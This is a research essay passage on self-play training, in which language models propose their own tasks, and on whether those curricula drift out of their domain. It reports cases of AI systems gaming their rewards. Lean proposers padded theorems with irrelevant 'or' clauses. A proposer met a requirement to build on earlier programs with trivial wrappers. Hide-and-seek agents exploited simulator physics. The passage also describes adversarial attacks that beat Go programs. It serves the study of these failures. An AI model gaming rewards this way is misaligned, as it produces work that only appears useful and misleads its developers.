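A task's subject can still affect the proposer's reward indirectly, by changing how often the solver succeeds. This effect may be small in deduction tasks, since the program contains every rule the solver needs. It can be larger in induction tasks, where the program is hidden. Suppose the message says that the program calculates body mass index, and one of the examples turns a weight of 80 kilograms and a height of 2 metres into 20. A solver that knows the formula, weight divided by height squared, can write the program at once, while one that doesn't has to work it out from the numbers.

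*CompassPlay* gives an example of a reward that does include a target. It starts from the same observation, that tasks with equal success rates can have different value as training. For each partly solved task, it calculates the gradient g, which is the direction in which the weights would have to change to affect the solver's error on that task most quickly. It calculates a second gradient, g\_ref, for a set of reference problems that the researchers chose. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two:

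r = ⟨g, g\_ref⟩ / ( ‖g‖ ‖g\_ref‖ )

The reward is the inner product of the two gradients divided by the product of their lengths, so it lies between −1 and 1. It is high when practice on the new task should also reduce the solver's error on the reference problems.

In the coding experiments, the solver trained on Python puzzles, but the reference set consisted of 32 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The researchers were therefore steering a coding curriculum towards mathematical ability. A developer who wanted a specialist could presumably choose reference problems from the specialist's own field. This would favour tasks that help in that field, but it would not exclude tasks on other subjects that also helped.

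### What each limit excludes

The proposer's reward does not keep the Absolute Zero Reasoner within a domain, so any limit has to come from the prompt or from the checks on proposals.

In the prompt, Zhao and colleagues ask for a new Python function with one matching input and describe the exercise as an I.Q. test. They want programs that require many steps of reasoning, and suggest data structures such as trees and graphs and techniques such as recursion. These suggestions steer the proposer towards puzzles like those in a computer science course, but they do not forbid any subject. Training can also change how closely the model follows the prompt. For instance, Zhao and colleagues ask for creative programs that differ from the examples, but the main reward has no term for creativity.

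The required format is a stricter limit. A deduction or abduction proposal must contain a function named f and an input for it, each in its own marked block, and the function must return a value when Python runs it. These requirements exclude essays, negotiations, conversations and any other task without a computable answer. They also exclude long tasks that use tools, since the solver gives a single answer to each question.

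The ban on certain packages has fifteen entries, including Python's tools for random numbers, dates, times, cryptographic hashing and starting other processes. It is meant to protect the computer and keep outputs predictable. This rule comes closest to limiting the subject, because it makes programs about calendars or cryptography harder to write. But a program can still work out the day of the week with ordinary arithmetic. The prompt also bans the listed words "in any form, even in comments". Read literally, this would rule out a variable called "time" in the epidemic program, but the proposer could call it "day" instead.

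The published list of banned packages includes none for connecting to the internet. Zhao and colleagues ask the proposer to avoid network requests, but a program that fetched an unchanging web page could in principle pass the checks they describe, unless the software running it blocked the request. They recommend that others run the code in a separate, safer service. This gap matters more for security than for the subject of the tasks.

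By definition, a valid program must give the same output every time it runs on the same input. The determinism check compares only two runs, so a program that gave an unusual answer once in a hundred runs would pass about 98 times in 100. The check rules out an epidemic model in which chance decides who gets infected, but it accepts one that multiplies the number of cases by a fixed rate each day, so programs can still model epidemics.

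The ten-second limit on running time excludes programs that need long calculations, such as a search through billions of possibilities. It appears in the prompt as an instruction and is not one of the three checks that Zhao and colleagues describe. The settings also cap each response at 8,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a task and any reasoning must fit within that length.

### Limits of form and limits of subject

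All of these restrictions determine what a task must look like and how Python can check it, but not what it may be about. The rules of chess limit both form and subject, whereas a valid Python function can be about anything that someone can express as a calculation, including drug doses, election results or the path of a missile.

This breadth was deliberate. Zhao and colleagues chose code partly because programming languages are Turing-complete, meaning they can express any computation given enough time and memory. In their NeurIPS abstract, they describe the result as "open-ended yet grounded learning". The grounding comes from running the code, which ties the reward to a correct answer but does not restrict the task to one field. For example, one program the model proposed during training calculates the area of a triangle from its sides, which is geometry as much as programming.

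The message in an induction task gives the proposer even more freedom. Infinitely many programs can fit the same few examples, so the message helps the solver identify the intended one. The prompt allows any message that does not contain the program itself, and the verifier runs the solver's program without checking the message. The proposer could describe the same calculation as an exercise with lists, a hospital's dosing rule or an order from a military commander, and each version could lead to the same correct program.

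Comments in programs are a second way for ordinary language to enter training. The system removes comments from the programs that first fill the buffer but keeps them in later ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that comments can carry hints from the proposer to the solver, and kept them after finding that removing them hurt performance. A developer who checked only the calculations would therefore miss part of what the solver reads during training.

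People can restrict the training tasks to one subject by hand. In *reproducing absolute zero*, Wingard describes how a team of three tried to rebuild Absolute Zero in about five days with a smaller model. To save time, they replaced the range of Python functions with one family of problems, finding inverses modulo a prime number. For example, the inverse of 3 modulo 7 is 5, because 3 times 5 is 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. The team adjusted the difficulty by capping the size of the prime, so that the model could solve about a quarter of the problems at first.

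With this restriction, the proposer can make a task harder by choosing larger numbers but cannot turn it into a task about medicine. The limit is part of the definition of an acceptable task, not the reward, so it would hold however strongly training favoured novelty. The team's run provides little evidence about how well a proposer learns under such a limit, because the model had trouble producing the required format and the proposer's reward stayed low until about step 180 of 200. Most specialist fields are also much harder to define than this branch of arithmetic. A developer could write a similar rule for a few well-specified kinds of calculation, but probably not for "programming" as a whole.

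### Permitted tasks and likely tasks

The design shows which tasks the system can accept and reward, but not how likely the proposer is to write them. A proposer that is allowed to write tasks about epidemics could write only tasks about lists of numbers throughout training, with the algorithm working as intended.

Chae and colleagues offer an argument that narrows the range somewhat. They treat each update as a reweighting of texts that the model could already write:

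π\_new(y | x) = π\_old(y | x) · w(y, x) / Z(x)

Here y is a text the model might write in response to a prompt x, w is a weight that rises with the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A text with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero however large w becomes. Chae and colleagues apply this to both roles and conclude that the solver cannot find answers, and the proposer cannot write tasks, that the starting model could not have produced.

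This only weakly limits the subject of the tasks. The starting model was pretrained on text about many subjects, so it already has some probability of generating programs about them. Further training can make those programs more common without creating anything new. The strict version of the argument also excludes very little, because language models give almost every text a probability slightly above zero.

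Chae and colleagues add a version for texts that are merely very unlikely. In each update, the total probability of these texts can grow by at most a constant factor, and they infer that it stays negligible. But this growth can compound over a whole run. If the factor were 1.05, 500 updates could in principle multiply the probability by about 40 billion. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas in a real model every prompt uses the same weights, so training on one can change the response to another. The prompts also change as new tasks enter the buffer and become examples.

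The starting model, the examples in the buffer and the solver's weaknesses all affect which permitted tasks the proposer writes, and the reward formula does not show any of these effects. Measuring how often a trained proposer writes tasks about subjects other than lists and strings requires a record of its tasks.

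## Evidence from games, simulated worlds and formal proof

A task written in Python can be about almost any subject. Board games, simulated worlds and formal proof restrict the subject to different degrees, and researchers have run self-play in all three. The results help separate the effects of self-play from those of the environment.

### The rules of a board game

AlphaZero sets its own exercises and remains a specialist. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learned three games from their rules, without any examples of human play. Its neural network starts with random weights. For each position, the network outputs a probability pₐ for every move a, and a value v, which estimates the result of the game. A search program uses these outputs to run 800 simulations of how play might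 continue, and AlphaZero favours the moves that the search visited most. At the end of the game, the rules give a result z of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training then changes the weights θ to reduce this quantity for each position:

l = (z − v)² − Σ qₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

Here qₐ is the probability the search assigned to move a. The term with z and v penalises wrong predictions of the result. The sum pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, which are usually better because the search looks ahead. The last term keeps the weights small.

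The formula contains nothing specific to chess, and Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm with nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. However, they trained a separate network for each game, so each resulting system plays only one.

Each network's outputs strictly limit it to its own game. The chess network chooses from 4,672 possible moves, one for each combination of 64 starting squares and 73 ways of moving a piece, so it has no output for placing a Go stone or writing a sentence. The shogi network has 11,259 possible moves, and the Go network has 362, one for each of the 361 points and one for passing. The program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero.

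Within those limits, AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go, according to the 2017 paper. The chess system then lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program.

AlphaZero's exercises grew harder as both sides improved from random play. This required no learnability reward, because each side was trying to win. Silver and colleagues tracked how often the system used the twelve most popular human openings, and found that it discovered all of them by itself. But every exercise was still a chess position, because each side could only set the other a problem by making a legal move.

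### Weaknesses inside a closed domain

Self-play can confine a system to one game without preparing it for every situation in that game. Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty, black or white, which gives about 10¹⁷² arrangements, not all of them legal. AlphaZero's training in Go used fewer than three billion positions. A self-play system trains mostly on positions that its own copies reach, so it may never lose a game during training because of a weakness that no copy exploits.

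Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, searched for such weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that also learned by self-play. They trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, and these won more than 97% of their games against it at settings where it plays better than any human. The attacking programs won by steering KataGo into positions where it made serious blunders, not by playing Go well.

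The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, which suggests the problem is not specific to KataGo. Human experts could learn the method and beat these programs consistently without a computer's help. Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the core weakness.

A closed domain therefore limits what a specialist system can do but does not guarantee that it will perform well there. KataGo only played Go, and the worst outcome was a lost game. A specialist system that controlled a chemical plant could also stay within its domain and still fail badly in a situation that its training had not covered.

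### What a simulator allows

A chess program enforces the same rules its designers have in mind. This is harder to achieve in a simulation of the physical world. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The agents earned reward for hiding or seeking, but not for using tools.

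Baker and colleagues identified six phases of strategy, each of which pressured the other team to adapt. For example, hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and seekers then learned to get over the walls with ramps. In a later strategy, known as box surfing, a seeker climbed onto a box, gripped it and rode it across the floor to reach hiders inside a shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents propel themselves even when they were not standing on the ground.

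The agents that surfed on boxes were still playing hide-and-seek, so the subject of the tasks had not changed. They had found a move that the physics allowed but that a person planning the game would probably not have considered. A self-play system's domain is whatever behaviour the simulator allows and is rewarded, which may be wider than what its designers had in mind.

### Tasks for virtual worlds

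Researchers who want general agents deliberately widen the range of tasks. DeepMind's XLand, introduced in 2021, is a simulated world that can produce a very large number of tasks by combining terrain, objects and goals. AdA, the agent whose progress began to level off after about a month, trained in a later version. In both versions, people designed the space of tasks and a program selected from it, so the curriculum could include only the kinds of task in that space.

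Language models can now write the training tasks, and their instructions may be narrow or broad. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes a narrow case, in which a language model writes tasks for an agent learning the survival game Craftax. The model is prompted to write small tasks that each let the agent practise one skill it needs in the full game. The model can change the world and the game's mechanics only through a fixed programming interface, and it chooses the agent's goals from the game's list of achievements. It therefore can't create a medical task, for example, even if it can answer medical questions.

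Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, aimed much more broadly, for an agent that could act in many virtual worlds and eventually in the physical one. SIMA 2 is a version of the language model Gemini that takes a game's screen as input, controls the keyboard and mouse, and can also write text. The team trained it mainly on recordings of people playing, then by reinforcement learning on tasks people had suggested. Julian Togelius, a games researcher quoted in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, called the result interesting because earlier attempts to train one system to play several games had not succeeded.

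The team then let SIMA 2 practise without human tasks or demonstrations in ASKA, a Viking survival game that it had not trained on. Each round had four steps:

1. A Gemini model, the task setter, looked at the current state of the game and wrote an instruction that the agent could probably carry out.
2. SIMA 2 attempted the task.
3. Another Gemini model watched the video and scored the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as a success.
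4. The team trained SIMA 2 on the scored attempts.

To measure improvement separately from task-setting, the team first ran the process on a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 was scored as successful on fewer than a quarter of them at the start and on all of them by the end. Its average score eventually passed that of experienced human players. However, the same Gemini model supplied both the scores and the reward, so some of the gain could reflect biases in its scoring.

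The test of the full process is more convincing because it measured progress in the game itself. People gave the trained agent instructions and recorded how far it got through ASKA's sequence of technologies. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. During training, the task setter received results from earlier attempts and concentrated on weak skills, such as using the unfamiliar crafting menu.

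The setup steered this curriculum strongly towards one subject, because the SIMA Team had prompted the task setter to concentrate on skills that help a player advance, and the agent could act only inside ASKA. The team measured the agent's progress but not the range of instructions that the task setter wrote, so the results provide little evidence about whether the instructions drifted. They do show that an agent can learn new skills in a virtual world from tasks chosen by a model rather than by the designers.

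The team also trained SIMA 2 in worlds that Genie 3, another DeepMind model, generated from text or images. SIMA 2 practised in urban scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and improved on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most test tasks in natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom. The skill therefore carried over to surroundings where it had not practised, although most tasks in both settings involved navigating to an object or place.

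These gains may not be typical. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) tested several self-improvement methods on agents that had to learn video games without assigned tasks, human demonstrations or outside knowledge of the games. No method raised performance consistently across all the games.

Generated worlds could remove the fixed boundary that a single game provides. Google DeepMind's Genie 4, announced in October 2026, generates such worlds. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, its scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as those of Genie 3, and DeepMind says that such worlds could train agents like SIMA. Anyone training an agent there would have to rely on the prompts, the task setter and the scoring to keep it to one subject. TechRadar's opinion piece *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible*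 adds that an agent trained on inaccurate physics could become very good at solving problems that don't exist outside the simulation. Box surfing is a small example of this.

### Valid proofs and worthwhile theorems

Formal mathematics lies between board games and Python. In a language such as Lean, people write theorems and proofs as code, and a program checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules. This checker is an unusually strict verifier, but it does not test whether a theorem is worth proving, so it also accepts valid proofs of trivial facts, such as that 7 is greater than 3.

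*Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) argued that if two provers train through self-play on theorems from an existing collection, they may not improve at problems very different from those in the collection. To make progress on Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a prover would need to practice on theorems that are useful for that goal but not too difficult for its current ability. The paper therefore proposed treating inventing conjectures and searching for proofs as a single problem.

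Some later systems work without a target. Minimo, which Poesia and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts from axioms alone and builds up mathematics by making conjectures and trying to prove them. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) narrows the setting to three axioms and one rule of inference. An agent in that system cannot leave its domain, because everything it proves must follow from those axioms. The paper also tests whether the agent's discoveries are useful by giving them to a language model as aids for proving other theorems.

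Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (STP, 2025) uses language models to prove theorems in Lean. Its proposer, known in this field as a conjecturer, starts from theorems the system has already proved and writes related conjectures. *LeanConjecturer* (2025), which presents another way to generate conjectures, reports that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on particular topics even when the starting theorems are diverse. This is task drift towards a narrower range of subjects, whereas the argument about open-ended curricula predicts drift towards a wider one.

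The quality of the theorems can also decline. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, note that proposers tend to produce theorems that are artificially complex and not fundamental. They represent mathematics as a graph, with theorems as points and lines joining those with similar meanings. Because rewarding difficulty had not produced variety on its own, they define an explicit measure of how diverse a proposer's theorems are across this graph and give an algorithm that increases it step by step.

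### A guide that scores relevance

The most detailed evidence of this decline comes from Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They wanted a system to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems in Lean, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model already specialised in Lean, and made three copies to act as solver, proposer and guide.

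In each round, the proposer sees every theorem that the solver has not yet proved and writes one simpler, related theorem for each. The solver makes eight attempts at each original theorem and each new one. The guide scores the new theorems, and the proposer's reward multiplies this score by one for difficulty:

R = R\_solve · R\_guide

If s is the solver's success rate, R\_solve is 1 − s, as in Absolute Zero. It is zero if every attempt fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The guide's score comes from a marking scheme:

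R\_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

Relevance to the original theorem is scored from 0 to 5, and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero.

This scheme bans convoluted theorems but only discourages irrelevant ones. A clean, non-trivial theorem with no connection to the target scores 1 for relevance and 4 out of a possible 8 overall. If the solver proves it in one of eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.875 × 4, or 3.5. An ideally relevant theorem that the solver proves in five of eight attempts earns at most 0.375 × 8, or 3. The proposer can therefore earn more by going off topic if that makes the task harder. In practice, the guide's scores started high and stayed high, probably because the proposer always had a target theorem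 in its prompt.

Bailey and colleagues tested the parts of the method by removing them. They fitted a curve to each run to estimate the share of theorems the run would eventually solve.

| Version | Proposer sees an unsolved theorem | Guide affects reward | Proposer keeps learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Best, with an estimated limit of 67.1% |
| No guide | Yes | No | Yes | Estimated limit of 65.5% |
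| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Worse than either version above, but better than no self-play |
| No target | No | No | Yes | No better than no self-play |

The version without a target is the closest to an unrestricted curriculum. The proposer was prompted to produce an interesting theorem from a random area of mathematics, and its reward depended only on difficulty. It produced many suitably difficult theorems, but practising on them did not help the solver prove more of the original 3,323. This counts against the idea that any steady supply of learnable tasks builds useful ability, at least within mathematics.

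Removing only the guide caused a slower failure. After about four million generated texts, the proposer began to write far more theorems that the solver could prove, and their quality collapsed. More than 80% had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems. The proposer's conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length.

One such theorem is that, for any number x greater than 2, x² is greater than 4, or x is a whole number, or x³ is less than 1. The first part is always true, so the other two are clutter. With enough clutter, the solver will sometimes fail to find the part it can prove. The proposer is then rewarded for the solver's intermediate success rate, even though the theorem teaches the solver almost nothing.

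The guide prevented this collapse, but its benefit to the solver was modest. The estimated limits with and without the guide differ by 1.6 percentage points, and Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1. However, the full method was ahead throughout training. The complete system eventually proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that training without self-play had never solved. It also solved more theorems than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover that had four attempts at each.

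People supplied much of the guide's judgement. Bailey and colleagues ran a long test, read the theorems that the proposer wrote, identified their flaws and instructed the guide to mark down theorems that had them. The marking scheme therefore covers failures they had already noticed. Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems will need a guide that learns during training. This might improve the choice of exercises, but the designers would then control neither the exercises nor what counts as relevant.

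*CompassPlay* measures relevance without a judge. On the same 3,323 theorems, it uses the gradient comparison from its coding experiments, with a verified proof of a related theorem as the reference.

A simpler precaution is to stop the proposer from learning at all. AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for olympiad problems, uses a fixed Gemini model to write variants of the problem it is trying to solve, and trains on them. A fixed proposer is more predictable and cannot learn to exploit its reward. But in the test by Bailey and colleagues, the solver soon mastered most of what the fixed proposer could offer, which left fewer useful exercises and made the curriculum less open-ended.

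Self-play can also stall because of the solver. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with another common algorithm, its answers became almost identical from one attempt to the next. The solver then proved most theorems either on every attempt or on none, so the proposer received almost no reward and stopped learning.

### Systems that begin with broad knowledge

AlphaZero is narrow because it started from random weights and its outputs are restricted, so self-play was not needed to keep it narrow. A language model has neither limit, so AlphaZero's record is little evidence that a coding model that writes its own exercises will stay within its domain.

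SIMA 2 and the Lean provers are better evidence because they began as language models. Training SIMA 2 to play games reduced its general abilities but preserved most of them. The SIMA Team compared it with the original Gemini model after training on recordings and again after reinforcement learning. After both stages, it scored 8.4% lower than the original on a coding test, 15.4% lower on competition mathematics and 19.5% lower on difficult science questions. The team describes these losses as minor, although the loss in science seems substantial. To preserve Gemini's abilities, the team had mixed the game recordings with the kind of data Gemini was originally trained on, which a developer who wanted a narrower agent could leave out. All of this training and testing took place before SIMA 2 began to practise on tasks that Gemini proposed.

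DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had lost more of its ability to follow instructions, which Bailey and colleagues attribute to its intensive training in Lean. When they asked it to act as the guide, it produced the required format only 54.7% of the time. This fits Drexler's expectation that strong optimisation for one task weakens abilities the task does not use. Yet further training on only 2,048 examples raised the figure to more than 99%. The model had either kept much of the ability in a form that a test of its behaviour did not reveal, or could relearn it with very little training. In either case, a low score outside the domain would not show that the limit was hard to remove.

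The theorem provers are also the closest parallel to Absolute Zero, since in both a language model writes the tasks and gets a higher reward for difficult ones. When the provers' task-writing models went wrong, they repeated topics or added clutter, which was evidently an easier way to reach the right difficulty than finding new subjects. However, they had less room to do anything else in Lean than they would have had in Python and plain-language messages.

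## Records of the tasks language models propose

Developers can record every task a proposer writes, whether it is a Python puzzle or a question in ordinary language. These records can show whether the tasks drift during training, and in which direction.

Tasks can drift in four ways, and several can occur in one curriculum. In the running example, the proposer starts with programs that add up the distinct numbers in a list. The tasks become harder if the programs gain loops and conditions that take more steps to follow. They become narrower if almost every program removes duplicates and only the numbers change. They become faulty if the supposed answer is wrong, no answer exists, or the solver can already see it. They leave the domain if the programs start calculating drug doses, with messages that explain the pharmacology.

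Only the last of these takes a coding specialist outside its field. The other three can spoil its training, and some of the usual measurements do not distinguish between them.

### More complex programs

Zhao and colleagues logged several properties of the programs that their seven-billion-parameter base model proposed over a training run of at most 500 steps, including two measures of complexity. The ComplexiPy score rises with each branch or loop, and rises more when one is inside another. The Halstead metric depends on how many operators a program uses and how many values they act on.

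The other two measure variety. Edit distance is the average number of changes needed to turn a program's structure into that of each program in a reference set. Answer diversity is 1 − p, where p is the share of earlier tasks with the same answer. If 5% of earlier tasks had the answer 7, a new task with that answer scores 0.95.

All of these measures rose during training, although the reward included none of them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the proposer learned to write increasingly challenging tasks. Their reward should produce this, since old tasks stop earning reward as the solver improves. Zhao and colleagues also rewarded diversity directly, but this made no significant difference to performance.

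Zhao and colleagues then compared the proposer's programs with the versions the solver reconstructed in induction tasks. The proposer's version scored 0.27 points higher for complexity on average. They infer that the proposer often makes code look more convoluted. The gap is small, equivalent to about one extra branch in every four programs. Part of it may be due to the solver writing tidy code.

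One of the printed abduction tasks is convoluted. Its code fills a grid using only the length of the input list, although according to the proposer's comments it rebuilds the grid from a jumbled list by following an elaborate path. Another comment mentions a further transformation, perhaps involving prime numbers, but the code after it leaves the grid unchanged. The solver has to find an input that produces a particular sequence of sixteen numbers, and any list of twenty items works.

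### Complexity and subject matter

These measures are poor evidence of a program's subject. For example, a program might add up all the prices in a list above a threshold. If the proposer replaces "price" with "viral load", the program has a new subject, but its complexity and answers stay the same and its structure barely changes. If the proposer instead puts the original program inside three more loops, its complexity rises sharply, but it is still about prices.

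Edit distance also depends partly on complexity, because longer programs usually take more changes to turn into one another. The average distance could therefore rise just because the programs grew. Answer diversity reveals little about the subjects of the tasks, because most answers are numbers, lists or short strings. The number 20, for example, could be a body mass index or the sum of a list.

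The upward trends in Absolute Zero are compatible with a proposer that kept writing about lists and with one that moved on to epidemiology. The examples that Zhao and colleagues print favour the first possibility. The paper mentions string manipulation, dynamic programming algorithms and some practical calculations, such as the area of a triangle. Nearly all the programs it shows in full operate on lists of whole numbers, for instance by finding pairs with a given product or the longest stretch with at most two distinct values. However, the researchers chose these programs to illustrate types of reasoning, so the examples are weak evidence about what the proposer usually wrote.

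### Repetition in R-Zero

Narrowing is easier to find in R-Zero, a system that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It trains a proposer, known as the Challenger, and a solver from the same starting model, and they take turns to learn. The proposer writes mathematics questions in ordinary language, so there is no program to run for the correct answer. Instead, the solver attempts each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If s is the share of attempts that give this answer, the proposer's reward for difficulty is:

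R = min(s, 1 − s)

The reward is highest, at 0.5, when half of the attempts agree. R-Zero also subtracts a penalty for repetition. It groups similarly worded questions in the current batch, and each question's penalty grows with the size of its group.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) followed R-Zero for five rounds of training. The repetition penalty fell over time, which would normally mean the questions were becoming more varied, but other measures of repetition rose. Li and colleagues call this the "diversity illusion" and trace it to two flaws in the penalty. It covers only the current batch, so the proposer can return to kinds of question that earned reward in earlier rounds. It also compares only the wording, so it can miss questions that look different but need the same method.

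To detect repeated methods, Li and colleagues had a coding model translate each question into a short Python function that solves it. The function has no descriptive names and takes the question's numbers as inputs. A question that gives the total number of heads and legs in a group of chickens and rabbits becomes two equations with two unknowns, and a question that gives the total number of vehicles and wheels in a group of cars and motorcycles becomes almost the same equations. A second model then converts each function into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They use the similarity of two embeddings to measure how similar the methods are.

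In a further check, GPT-4o compared each new question with the three most similar questions from earlier rounds and classified it as a duplicate or not. For R-Zero, the share classified as duplicates rose from 71% to 84%.

The level of these figures partly reflects a broad definition of "duplicate". Li and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt, and to count two questions as duplicates if they use the same technique, even if one is about geometry and the other algebra. The rise may also be partly automatic, since a growing stock of past questions makes a close match more likely. The comparison with R-Diverse, their modified version of R-Zero, is more informative because its stock of past questions also grew, yet its share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53%.

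Zhao and colleagues may have seen something similar in Absolute Zero. When they favoured recent programs as examples for the proposer, instead of picking them at random, they observed "potential collapse", though they don't describe it further.

### A reward for moving away from old questions

R-Diverse keeps R-Zero's reward for difficulty but measures repetition by method instead of wording. It also adds a penalty for similarity to questions from earlier rounds. If m is a question's similarity to its closest match and a is its average similarity to all stored questions, the added penalty is:

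P = ½ · max(0, m − 0.5) + ½ · max(0, a − 0.25)

A question with a closest match of 0.9 and an average similarity of 0.45 receives a penalty of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which is large given that the reward for difficulty is at most 0.5. The first term discourages copying a particular question, and the second discourages writing more questions in an area that already has many. Li and colleagues also draw 30% of the solver's training set from past questions to keep it from forgetting what it has learned.

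They compared the two systems on seven sets of mathematics problems:

| Average score in mathematics | Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters | Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| R-Zero after three rounds | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| R-Zero after five rounds | 42.9 | 53.1 |
| R-Diverse after three rounds | 50.7 | 55.4 |
| R-Diverse after five rounds | 52.6 | 56.5 |

With the smaller model, R-Zero lost almost all its gains, while R-Diverse improved in every round. R-Zero declined much less with the larger model. When Li and colleagues removed the parts of R-Diverse that use past questions, the smaller model's score fell by 3.0 points. Going back to comparing wording lowered it by 2.1 points.

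These results suggest that repetition caused much of R-Zero's decline. Wrong answers may have contributed, since R-Zero trains its solver on the most common answer, which is sometimes wrong. But R-Diverse does the same, and it did not decline over five rounds. The test scores are better evidence for the remedy than the measures of repetition are. R-Diverse is trained to do well on one of those measures, and GPT-4o was shown only the past questions that measure had selected.

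Li and colleagues found a narrowing in methods. Their translation of questions into Python deliberately removes the subject, so a question about apples and one about planets count as the same if the calculation is the same. A proposer could therefore use fewer methods while covering more subjects, and this analysis would detect only the drop in methods.

The remedy also creates the kind of pressure described in the argument about open-ended curricula, because it rewards the proposer for writing questions unlike its earlier ones, but not for staying in mathematics. A history question with a one-word answer could earn the full reward for difficulty if half of the solver's attempts agreed. Two other features make such questions less likely. Li and colleagues prompt the proposer to act as a setter of competition mathematics problems and list fields from algebra to calculus. They also penalise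 it for moving too far from the starting model, which Absolute Zero does not do. They describe the resulting curriculum as mathematical, but they don't report checking whether any questions fell outside mathematics.

### Questions with no answer

R-Diverse's questions seem to have become harder. Li and colleagues took 200 questions from each round and used GPT-4o's answers as the correct ones. The untrained starting model got 47.5% of the first-round questions right and 39.0% of the fifth-round questions. Its score could also have fallen because more of the later questions had no answer or because GPT-4o got more of them wrong.

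Li and colleagues print questions to show how tasks in the R-Zero framework become more sophisticated from one round to the next, but several of these questions are faulty. One from the first round is to find the smallest positive whole number n such that n² has twice as many divisors as n. No such n exists, because a square always has an odd number of divisors and twice a whole number is even.

A fifth-round question on the same theme defines a new class of "super-divisible" numbers using Euler's function φ(n), which counts the whole numbers from 1 to n that share no factor with n apart from 1. A number n belongs to the class if dividing φ(n) by each divisor of n leaves a prime remainder. But 1 divides every number, and dividing by 1 leaves a remainder of 0, which is not prime. The class is therefore empty, and the question has no answer either.

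Other questions are much easier than they look. One from the second round asks for the smallest positive whole number that is a perfect cube, has digits whose product is a perfect square, and is not divisible by any prime below 10. The answer is 1, which meets all three conditions. The unnecessary conditions resemble the clutter that the Lean proposer added to its theorems.

Another first-round question shows how the solver could learn something false. It asks how many divisors the 2,023rd term of a sequence has, where each term is the previous term multiplied by one more than itself. The first five terms, 1, 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, have 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 divisors, but the sixth has 64, and later terms quickly become too large for anyone to factorise. A solver could easily conclude from the first five terms that the number of divisors doubles every time. If half of its attempts gave the answer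 that follows from doubling, the question would earn the highest possible reward for difficulty, and the solver would then be rewarded for repeating the mistake.

Li and colleagues selected these examples, so the examples don't show how common such faults are. Some come from the first round, so long training is not the only cause of the faults. The rate of faulty questions could still rise as training continues, because harder questions give the solver more chances to settle on the same wrong answer.

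Absolute Zero avoids this kind of error by running each program in Python and taking the output as the correct answer, but its tasks can still be worthless. Zhao and colleagues found that some programs contained variables that gave away the answer. Removing these variables automatically lowered performance, so the team left them in. They suggest that the solver may benefit from reasoning its way to an answer even when it is visible.

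Another experiment required some new programs to build on earlier ones, which was expected to make the tasks progressively harder. The proposer often wrote a program that only returned the earlier program's result, which met the requirement but made the new task no harder than the old one.

### Domains that exist only in a prompt

Absolute Zero and R-Zero train on questions with definite answers. Many tasks people give language models, such as writing a difficult email, have no single correct answer. Some newer systems therefore use a judge, a model that scores answers for quality.

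Language Self-Play, a 2025 method from Meta, uses a judge that does not change during training. Li and colleagues cite it as one of several methods in which training may collapse after early gains. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed judge limits how far the solver can improve, because once the solver's answers are all good enough that the judge can no longer tell better from worse, the scores stop helping the solver improve. G-Zero, also from 2026, uses no judge. Its proposer writes hints, which the system uses to create pairs of preferred and rejected answers for the solver to learn from.

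J-Zero trains the judge along with the proposer and the solver. The domain is defined almost entirely by the proposer's prompt, which Chu and colleagues adapted from G-Zero's. They ask the proposer for a challenging request that a real user might make, list examples such as writing, explanation, advice, planning, analysis, coding and role-play, and tell it to keep mathematics and logic to at most about one request in six. The proposer must also put its request between two markers, but no program checks what the request is about.

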